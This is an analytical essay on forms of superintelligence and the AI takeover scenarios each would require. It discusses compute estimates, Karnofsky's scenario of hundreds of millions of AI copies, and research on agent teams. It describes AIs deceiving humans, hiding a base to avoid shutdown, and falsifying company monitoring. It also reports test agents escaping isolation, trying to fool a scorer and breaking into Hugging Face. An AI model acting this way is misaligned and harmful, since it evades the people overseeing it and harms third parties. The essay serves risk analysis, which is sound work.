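# Faster, More Numerous or Better: Which Form of Superintelligence Each AI Takeover Scenario Requires

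## Three ways a mind can surpass ours: faster, more numerous, better

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of intelligence, usually a machine's, that thinks far better than humans do in almost every field that matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this usual definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Much of the concern about advanced AI is about what such a system could do to the society that built it. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize decisive control from humans against their will. Disempowerment is a broader term for humans losing the ability to steer their future, either because AI systems seize it or because human influence gradually shrinks.

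Bostrom's definition specifies how well a superintelligence must perform, but not how it does so. In chapter 3 of the book he distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. In *Superintelligence 5*, her post on the chapter, Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book in 2014, compared these forms to three ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. The distinction matters for takeover because scenarios described with the word "superintelligence" can require quite different machines. Some need an AI that no human could outthink, while others need only a great many AIs at about the level of a competent professional.

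### The three definitions

A speed superintelligence, in Bostrom's words, "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". An everyday relative is a chess player who gets an hour to think for every minute on the opponent's clock. The player has no new knowledge and no new talent, only more time. Bostrom's own example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the passage: at ten thousand times human speed the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it gets through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. (The arithmetic holds: a thousand years divided by a million is a little under nine hours.)

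To a mind running ten thousand times faster than ours, the outside world would seem almost still. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which takes several hours to reach the carpet. That is an overestimate, since a one-metre fall takes just under half a second and would seem to last about an hour and a quarter. Such a mind would spend most of its time waiting for things to happen, and Bostrom suggests that it might cope by being tiny or by living in a virtual world.

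A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". The everyday example is a company. The Lifeboat Foundation's short explainer *Superintelligence* (2023) describes a hamburger franchise, where different staff run different restaurants, and the building of a space shuttle, where different engineers work on different components. In both, people break the work into parts, do the parts side by side and check each one separately. Such a system improves when it gains members or is better organised. In an AI collective, the members would be running copies of the same trained model.

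The word "current" in this definition means that a collective superintelligence has to beat the best organisations that now exist, so firms and states don't qualify even though they already do things that no individual can. A participant in Grace's reading group found this strange, since the threshold moves as organisations improve, and Bostrom allows that present-day humanity might approach superintelligence by the standard of the Pleistocene. A million AI copies could therefore qualify in a world of purely human organisations but not in one where every large firm runs a million copies of its own.

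A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". It can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot carry out in practice, though it need not be better or faster at the tasks humans can do. Bostrom compares this to the gap between humans and other animals, and to the gap between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it. Another thousand hours of listening would not teach someone with congenital amusia to recognise or hum a simple tune. Quality differs from extreme speed in practice, even though a person with enough paper and patience could in principle work through any computation that a machine can. For many problems, the work would take longer than a human lifetime, and probably too long even for a human mind sped up as much as is plausible.

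The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had drawn much the same distinction two decades earlier in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a human-equivalent mind that merely thinks faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than faster thinking, though he found it hard to say precisely what. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. If the dog's mind were cleverly rewired and then sped up, the result might be different. Vinge also observed that most speculation about superintelligence in his day assumed the weak kind.

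Conversely, an AI on deliberately limited hardware could think at human speed and still be superintelligent in quality, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) pointed out. Their paper, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposes making AI safer by capping its abilities at human levels.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom claims that the three forms differ in their direct reach, meaning that each is especially good at different tasks. He argues that their indirect reach is the same, because any of them could in time build the others. A large population of copies could do AI research until it produced a better mind. A very fast mind could spend subjective centuries on the same project. A better mind could find ways to run itself faster or in greater numbers.

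*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further, arguing that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could achieve all three forms, so AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. It concludes that the debate over how quickly one would turn into the other resolves "from definitions" in favour of a sudden jump. This inference seems hasty, because knowing that one form *can* lead to another doesn't tell us how long the conversion takes, how many chips it uses or whether anyone notices while it is under way. Only direct reach counts in a scenario that lasts a weekend, but indirect reach may matter most in one that lasts five years.

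It is reasonable to expect machines to gain at least speed and numbers without any breakthrough in quality. According to Grace's summary of the chapter, Bostrom says that digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. Software is also easy to copy. Trazzi and Yampolskiy rightly caution that clock rates do not translate into speed of thought, because the brain does far more in parallel than a processor does. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also puts faster thought and copying ahead of any improvement in the quality of an AI's cognition. It argues that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, citing the many groups in history that exploited fairly small leads in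 science, technology or strategy. These precedents make the claim plausible in general, but which dimension would be enough depends on the task.

Other definitions deliberately combine the three forms. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets the threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI) at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, and say they set the bar this high to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives. This is reasonable for a report on technical progress, but any mixture of the three forms could pass the test.

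### Where speed beats numbers

One copy of an AI running at a hundred times human speed does a hundred days of human thinking per day, and so do a hundred copies running at human speed. Grace found three differences between the two options, all in favour of the fast copy.

Numbers help only when people can split a task into parts and work on them at once. Her example is looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching together would find it only a little sooner than one would.

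A large group also spends more effort on communication than a single fast thinker, because its members have to tell each other what they have found. How much more is hard to measure, as the discussion under Grace's post shows. One commenter, Phil Goetz, claimed from four lists of significant advances that output per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists rose, which would leave the total flat. He attributed this to limited attention, since a field can read only so many papers and most of its reading goes to a few of them. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene said that the founding experiment was simple, but that a publishable one some years later meant stacking pristine sheets with wires in very specific places. Goetz had not posted his data,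 so his figures deserve little weight. Limited attention holds back a crowd but not a single fast thinker, whereas a shortage of easy discoveries would hold back both.

Finally, a collective cannot produce any single result as fast as a comparable fast mind can. Grace gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can step in as quickly as any individual would, but the company as a whole adds no new thinking in those seconds. Any intelligence the company contributes comes from procedures it designed months earlier.

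Grace concludes that a speed superintelligence can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. She considers one counterexample, the diversity of knowledge and approach in a group, but sets it aside because one fast system could try different approaches at different times. Her comparison of abilities looks right, but it is a weaker guide to what developers will build, since running more copies of a model mostly takes more chips, while making one copy think a hundred times faster runs into limits of hardware design. AI copies would also avoid some of the difficulties human groups face. Genewein and colleagues note that a system's memory can be duplicated along with its code, and that identical copies could pool what they learn at high bandwidth, even averaging the raw learning signal.

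### The part of a task that does not speed up

Both speed and numbers run into the same piece of arithmetic, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law:

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here s is the speed-up, p is the share of a project that consists of thinking, and 1 − p is latency, the time spent waiting for a server's reply, a person's answer or an experiment's result. The speed-up shortens only the thinking. If a project takes 100 days, 70 of them thinking and 30 waiting, a mind that thinks a hundred times faster cuts the 70 days to 0.7 but still waits for 30. It finishes in 30.7 days, about 3.3 times as fast. If 99 of the 100 days are thinking, the same mind finishes in just under two days, about 50 times as fast.

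| Share of the task that is thinking (p) | Gain at 10× speed | Gain at 100× speed | Gain at 1,000,000× speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 | 999 |

The gain can never exceed 1/(1 − p), however fast the mind. In the row for 0.7, going from a hundredfold to a millionfold speed-up adds almost nothing. So the kind of work matters far more than the mind's speed, and kinds of work differ a lot. One of Grace's commenters pointed out that a superintelligent drug developer would, at least initially, still have to give patients the drug and wait years to see the effects. Sandberg (2018) notes that computing power still appears to be far from any fundamental limit, whereas communication has already reached its limit, the speed of light.

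The formula limits the gain from adding copies in the same way, if p now stands for the share of the task that many copies can work on at once and s for the number of copies. If 40 of the 70 days of thinking in the 100-day project consist of separate pieces, and the other 30 form a chain in which each step depends on the last, then p = 0.4. A hundred copies at human speed cut the 40 days to 0.4 and leave the other 60 unchanged, which makes the project 1.7 times as fast. One copy at a hundred times human speed makes it 3.3 times as fast. A hundred copies that each run at a hundred times human speed also make it 3.3 times as fast, because nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting. The result for added copies is an upper limit, since the formula leaves out the time copies spend communicating.

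A better mind can change p, but its quality does not fit into s. As Grace remarks, it is not obvious how one would multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor. If a better mind chose its experiments so well that the project needed 6 days of waiting instead of 30, the gain at human speed would be a modest 1.3. At a hundred times human speed, the project would take 6.7 days, a gain of about 15. Fast minds and large groups can also shift p to some extent, by simulating what they would otherwise test or by running experiments side by side. Much of the disagreement over how fast a takeover could go is about how far p can move.

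### What a scenario requires

A prerequisite is a capability without which a scenario cannot happen as described. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) shows how prerequisites can combine. It treats fast catastrophe after a jump in intelligence as a chain of six conditions, all of which must hold. The chain starts with a superintelligent agent, and later conditions include acquiring the knowledge the agent lacks and gaining catastrophic control. Each transition is either fast (minutes to a couple of weeks) or slow (months to years), and a single slow transition makes the whole catastrophe slow. The paper also describes two pathways that enter the chain at later points, and these would not require a superintelligent agent.

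Four questions bring out the prerequisites of any particular scenario:

- Which form of superintelligence does the decisive step need?
- Would the scenario survive with the other two forms at human level?
- What sets the pace?
- How much compute does it take?

The decisive step is the one after which humans can no longer undo the result. "Human level" means thinking about as fast as a person (speed), reasoning about as well as a strong professional (quality), or having about as many workers as a large human organisation (number). If a plan would still work with AIs no cleverer than good professionals, it does not require superhuman quality, even if the scenario describes its AIs as brilliant.

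In his essay, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to the outside, by captors who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The decisive step is persuasion, and the form of superintelligence it needs is speed, since Vinge stipulates a single, human-equivalent mind. Each minute the captors take to read a message lasts nearly two years for the prisoner, who therefore has ample time to plan but very little feedback. This lack of feedback is the story's weak point, because good persuasion usually depends on seeing how the other person reacts. Vinge also expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though two weeks would be about 38,000 years for the prisoner.

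Compute means computing power, which researchers count in operations (FLOP) or in numbers of a standard chip, Nvidia's H100. A count of operations alone does not show whether a system runs one fast copy or many slower ones. A thousand years of human-level thinking takes roughly the same number of operations whether one copy does it at a million times human speed or a million copies do it at human speed, and both finish within a day. The single fast copy is much harder to build because its operations have to finish one after another at an extreme rate.

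Any answer to the compute question also goes out of date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, more investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3, which multiply to 11.25 before rounding down. They estimate that even if investment stopped growing, the cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

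## Karnofsky's scenario: hundreds of millions of human-level AIs

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a takeover that requires a great many AIs but doesn't require them to be brilliant or to think fast, as Vinge's prisoner does. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Karnofsky sets aside whether AIs would ever want this and asks only whether they could do it if they tried.

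Karnofsky begins with the usual case for worry, taken from Bostrom, in which an AI far cleverer than any person invents weapons, breaks into the world's software, manipulates people and makes plans that no human could anticipate. He expects many readers to find this convincing, but he thinks the danger does not depend on it. His own version assumes an AI that can do roughly what a remote worker can do at a computer.

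### One training run, 300 million copies

The argument relies on a difference between training an AI model and running it (which engineers call inference). Training is expensive and happens once, while each copy of the finished model needs only enough compute to run. Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors", which estimates the compute that human-level AI would need. He assumed 10^30 FLOP to train the first such system and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy:

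10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The developer could run about 300 million copies of the model for a year on the amount of compute used to train it. That is over a thousand times Google's staff, over a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's roughly five billion people of working age. These comparisons probably understate how much work the copies could do, because copies don't sleep. If each works three eight-hour shifts a day, 300 million copies do the work of about 950 million people.

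Karnofsky treats this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware, which might take the population into the billions. He compares the result to a planet with about as many people as Earth, all highly skilled, trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He argues that if this would worry us, an equally large population of AIs without bodies should too.

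A training run of 10^30 FLOP would keep about 30 million H100s running continuously for a year. Karnofsky set his example around 2036, which he considered fairly early, and said that a later date would only make the AI population larger.

### Staying switched on

Karnofsky concedes that if everyone could see that the AIs were hostile, people could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers. The AIs therefore need what he calls a "headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories.

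Karnofsky suggests several ways the AIs could get a base. They could recruit people through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment after the takeover, and these allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names. They could exploit security holes to falsify what a company sees on its own machines, so that it believes its AIs are earning money while they use its servers as a base. If they already operated drones and other military equipment, they might defend a site or make a deal with a government. Until they had a base, they would mostly behave, much as a population on the verge of revolt avoids hopeless individual attacks.

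Once the AIs have a headquarters, they can buy more chips and build factories there, and perhaps help make robots with hidden back doors. Humans might realize that the AIs there had harmful plans and still hesitate to attack the site, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. When the AIs at the site have enough resources to go on the offensive, AIs elsewhere join them.

Karnofsky also considers a world that restricts human-level AI to a tiny share of its computers. He describes this with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then find some human allies, earn money and rent more servers, until the allies were willingly or unwittingly running a huge population of AIs. This version requires a large supply of compute for sale and one AI that is good at hacking, which becomes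 numerous only later.

Both versions also need the copies to act together, which Karnofsky assumes from the outset. One objection to his scenario is that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would keep each other in check. He replies that only the AIs' total number and resources relative to humans' matter, provided that the AIs are willing to side with each other; otherwise, some of the 300 million would be working to catch the others.

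Copies of a single model have some reason to expect each other to act alike. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, also reported in August 2026 that about 700 AI agents had joined in an attack on the company Hugging Face. But hundreds of millions of copies would have to hide a common plan for months or years, while interacting many times with humans who might catch one of them.

### How many workers could today's chips run?

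In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A digital worker, or worker-equivalent, is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do.

Epoch estimated that OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, of which about 44%, or 480,000, were running models for users. These chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch assumed that they reach only 5 to 30% of their theoretical output. That gives about 10^25 FLOP a day.

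The next step converts operations into tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. Epoch guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, uses 50 to 300 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) for each token, at two operations per parameter. Each token then takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so 10^25 FLOP is enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch multiplied about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other customers, for a total of 20 trillion. Its median estimate was 19 trillion.

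The number of tokens in a day's work is much harder to estimate, and Epoch tried two methods. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, so an eight-hour day comes to around 240,000 tokens and 19 trillion tokens would match 80 million workers. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a job that takes a human an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would match 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods to get its figure of 7 million.

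Karnofsky's guess at the compute needed to run a human-level AI holds up surprisingly well. At 10^14 FLOP per second, an eight-hour day takes about 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP, so OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would be enough for 3.5 million workers, half of Epoch's figure. The remaining gap between a few million workers and his hundreds of millions comes from the number of chips. He assumes 10^30 FLOP over a year, about 270 times what OpenAI was using for inference.

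Counting by brains gives a much lower number. Epoch notes that at 10^15 FLOP per second, a common estimate for the human brain, the same compute runs only about 100,000 workers around the clock. (Epoch calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but by its own figures the gap is about 70.)

For the whole world, a better starting point is Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). It estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips in service at the end of 2025, the company's newest at the time, could write 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each request contains. Kimi K2.6 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, about as capable as GPT-5 on Epoch's index. The table converts these rates into workers at 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day each, and into copies at 35 tokens per second each, the slowest speed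 that Epoch thinks users would accept.

| Input text per request | Tokens written per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second | Workers at 8 million tokens a day | Workers at 800,000 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 220 million | 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 65 million | 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 5 million | 54 million |

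The highest estimate is about 400 times the lowest, with a factor of ten coming from METR's tasks and a factor of 40 from the length of the input. To write each new token, a chip must read stored data about all the text before it. With long inputs, these reads take up most of the memory's time, so each machine can run fewer copies.

Epoch considers 8,000 tokens close to average for a request and 25,000 typical for AI coding agents, whose longer sessions can reach several hundred thousand. A copy that spends days on a plan would resemble a coding agent, so the two lower rows, which give 5 to 650 million workers, seem more relevant.

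These figures are already out of date, and they leave out a lot of hardware, since Blackwell chips made up only about 40% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI expects capacity at a fixed model size to grow 3.4-fold a year, and its *Data Insights* gives a faster rate for agent-style work, 4.6-fold in a year. In October 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the compute buildout could support more AI agents than the US has workers. Karnofsky's population therefore looks less exotic than it did in 2022, at least when measured by output.

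Epoch counts only work on tasks that AIs can already do, so its figure does not measure the quality of that output. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR's very uncertain estimate is that human experts needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed. Six AI models with budgets of up to $10,000 made only small contributions. Ten million copies of a system that cannot do this kind of research would be a large workforce, but they would not match Karnofsky's scenario, which assumes human-level AIs.

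### Would human-level copies stay cheap?

Karnofsky's large population depends on a model that is hugely expensive to train and cheap to run. This was not guaranteed. Training costs about three times as much per token as running, so a training budget could write roughly three times as many tokens as the model learned from. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, a 2022 finding about how to spend a training budget well, a developer uses about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A run of 10^30 FLOP would then produce a model with about 90 trillion parameters, and the same compute could write about 5.5 quadrillion tokens. At GPT-5's rates of token use, that would be a year's work for 2 to 19 million people, instead of 950 million. (A model that large would presumably need fewer tokens per task, so this is probably too low.)

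*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* applies the same rule to a model whose training takes up a large fraction of the world's chips at the time of writing. The compute used to train that model could produce at least about 20 million tokens per second, which is equivalent to 200,000 to 2 million workers by the same conversion.

Developers have followed that path only partway. They have kept models fairly small and improved their answers by having them write long chains of reasoning first. This keeps the compute per token low but uses far more tokens. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle test in a configuration that used 172 times as much compute as a cheaper one. That configuration cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.

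Ryan Kidd argued in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) that nobody could run Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of human-level AIs if the first ones cost around $3,000 a task. He became somewhat less worried about collective and speed superintelligence and slightly more worried about the quality form. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If developers increase the computing power used to run each copy of a model a hundredfold instead of scaling up training, the chips that trained the model can run only 1% as many copies. He added that the first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would break the loop in which AIs earn money to rent more chips.

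Later prices give this some support. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) uses a METR chart to work out what AI agents cost per hour of equivalent human work. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its abilities. Ord cautions that the figures for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, since METR seems to have estimated their prices. The rise in cost still matters for Karnofsky's scenario, because its AIs would be doing long, difficult projects, where hourly costs were highest.

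I don't think the objection does lasting damage, though.

The price of any given ability falls quickly, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) pointed out in reply to a related essay by Ord. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found the same for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming benchmarks. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* calls GPT-5.2's efficiency gains over the o3 result a year earlier "stark".

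A hundredfold premium disappears in under two years if prices fall 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gave in September 2026. It takes a little over three years at the fourfold rate that Genewein and colleagues treat as a minimum. Gwern, commenting under Kidd's post, gave a reason to expect something closer to the faster rate. Developers can use an expensive reasoning model to generate worked solutions and train the next model on them, so that it reaches the same answers with much less searching.

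The premium would also have to be very large to make the number of copies unimpressive. A hundredfold increase in running costs would cut Karnofsky's 300 million copies to 3 million, still more than the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer. A thousandfold increase would leave 300,000. Expensive reasoning would therefore mostly delay the huge population, giving governments a few years with a smaller one.

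### Whether the numbers matter

A weak point in Karnofsky's argument is that he moves quickly from a large population to large resources. A company that gained 100 million competent workers within a year would still have to find them useful work. Watching over a city with drones divides easily into a million jobs, but a million analysts need managers, a plan and some way to avoid repeating each other's work. Most inventions also earn little until someone has built prototypes, run trials, obtained approval and found buyers. If competitors catch up within a year or two, much of the new workforce may not have paid for itself by then.

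However, the takeover may not need such a large population until the AIs fight openly. A hidden headquarters with a million worker-equivalents would need 9 to 93 million tokens per second. Using the middle row of the table, that is 0.15 to 1.5% of the Blackwell chips in service at the end of 2025, or roughly 5,000 to 50,000 chips. Whether anyone would notice them depends largely on the rules for monitoring compute. Renting them could become expensive, since Epoch estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. The AIs would avoid rental costs if they misused a company's own servers.

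Governments might also provide the headquarters. If the US and China both saw human-level AI as decisive for their security, each would have reason to build fortified research sites with their own power supply and to put AIs to work on weapons. The people running these sites would guard more against foreign spies and missiles than against their own AIs. The AIs would then need far less deception, and a few hundred thousand copies in the right place could matter more than 300 million spread across ordinary office work.

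### Does the scenario need speed?

Karnofsky never claims that a copy thinks faster than a person, although Kidd's summary of the scenario has a swarm of AIs winning partly through "faster cognitive speeds". Karnofsky's count depends only on the total amount of thinking, which fewer but faster copies could supply equally well.

Actual models don't clearly run faster than people on long tasks either. Epoch estimates that a model writing 35 tokens per second is about four times as fast as human thought. But if one copy had to write, one after another, the 100,000 to 1 million tokens GPT-5 uses on a task that takes a human an hour, it would need between 48 minutes and 8 hours. Operators can make each copy faster by running fewer on a machine, but the machine then produces less in total. Epoch acknowledges that its count of workers ignores running speed.

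Speed would matter more for the growth that Karnofsky expects after the first 300 million copies, because efficiency research includes sequences of experiments that extra copies can't shorten. Speed would also help if humans discovered the plan early and both sides had to react within hours. Recruiting allies, buying land and building factories would take months or years even for faster AIs, because these tasks depend on people and construction. Human-speed copies could still carry out the scenario, but only if they stayed hidden, or humans stayed undecided about them, for that long.

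## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: many agents acting together

Karnofsky assumed that the AI copies in his scenario would act together. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents did so without anyone asking them to. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and left their test environment. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

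OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. They warn that the model may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

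### From one request for help to 700 attackers

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a specified weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string called the "flag". The flag is unintentionally impossible to retrieve this way in an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets for several days of work.

Late on 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes on a server all the agents used, and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July the message board held over 70,000 messages and files. Their training may partly explain how quickly the agents organised. OpenAI says agents had been leaving each other notes on such a server since May, and that it trained the internal research model behind most of the attack while that earlier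 board existed.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would go through their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI ran no such check.

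The attack grew out of this effort. The agents hoped that Hugging Face stored records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test, and many were. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, but 97 wanted information about the scorer, and for about 60 that was the main motive. (GPT-5.6 Sol did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully.)

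On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials, and early the next morning it got the company's servers to release data. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They found little that helped them with the scorer. Around 01:30 on 12 July many agents stopped running at once, probably because some outside process ended them. All eleven leading coordinators were gone by early that morning, and the attack wound down.

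### How the agents divided the work

Before the attack, one agent did much of the organising. It had the same task as the agent that started the board, but a far larger budget, and it took over that agent's notes. "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything", it wrote in its reasoning. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients passed parts of the work on to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to this agent.

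Other coordinators took over during the attack, and agents specialised in what they called "lanes". Most chose a lane without being ordered to. Only 25 of the 100 agents mentioned above had joined because of an assignment or a division of labour.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. A shared file could have an owner, and any agent could call for a hold or post a veto. When the list of messages grew too long, an agent set up a mailbox for replies, and others did the same. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically.

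These rules worked unevenly. When the owner of one shared file went silent, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and replaced the missing file. The owner thanked the teammate when it returned. Another agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and the main organiser complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

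### Beyond one agent's reach, or only sooner?

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. The best evidence is that the agents ran experiments no lone agent could. An agent shuts down when it submits its answer, so it never sees how OpenAI scores it. On the board, an agent could arrange for information about the scoring to reach the others after its own run had ended. Other agents tried things that were likely to crash their own runs so that the rest could learn what happened. Coordinators told some agents to recruit volunteers that had little budget left.

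A faster agent could not have replaced these volunteers, because it too would have shut down when it submitted. But the volunteers contributed expendable runs more than thinking, so one agent that could restart with its notes intact might have learned the same things. In a takeover attempt, the nearest equivalent would be copies that humans catch and delete while the remaining copies learn what the humans are watching for.

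Having many agents seems mainly to have made the break-in itself happen sooner. A single agent found the credentials and the first way in, and another made the main advance that afternoon. Each discovery then reached hundreds of agents through the board. With so many searching, one of them was likely to find an opening early, but a lone agent with enough time might have got as far, though nobody has tested this. The investigators add that the group never found a general way around the scorer, and that much of the coordination may have been a distraction.

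### What controlled experiments on agent teams found

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of small team under controlled conditions. Members of an independent team work alone, and a final step joins their answers without checking them. A centralised team has a coordinator that hands out work and checks the results. Members of a decentralised team debate each other, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and discussion among members.

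The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations. Each team had the same total token budget as the single agent, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
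| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

On average the teams did 0.3% worse than one agent, but results differed greatly between tasks. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read the regulatory news while a second goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator can then combine the findings. In Minecraft crafting, each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although both were visible at once, and only the third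 agent's work was necessary.

Adding agents made performance worse here because the teams had to use part of a fixed budget for communication. Amdahl's law does not account for this effect. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a centralised team about 28 and a hybrid team about 44.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain. They call this their most robust finding, but that seems too strong. The result that holds up under their strictest statistical check is that models that do well alone also do well in teams. The threshold depends on an interaction between a model's solo score and the number of agents, and the evidence for that interaction is only suggestive after correction. The threshold did hold in 15 of 16 further comparisons on command-line and software tasks.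 On office tasks, however, decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent, which already succeeded 63% of the time.

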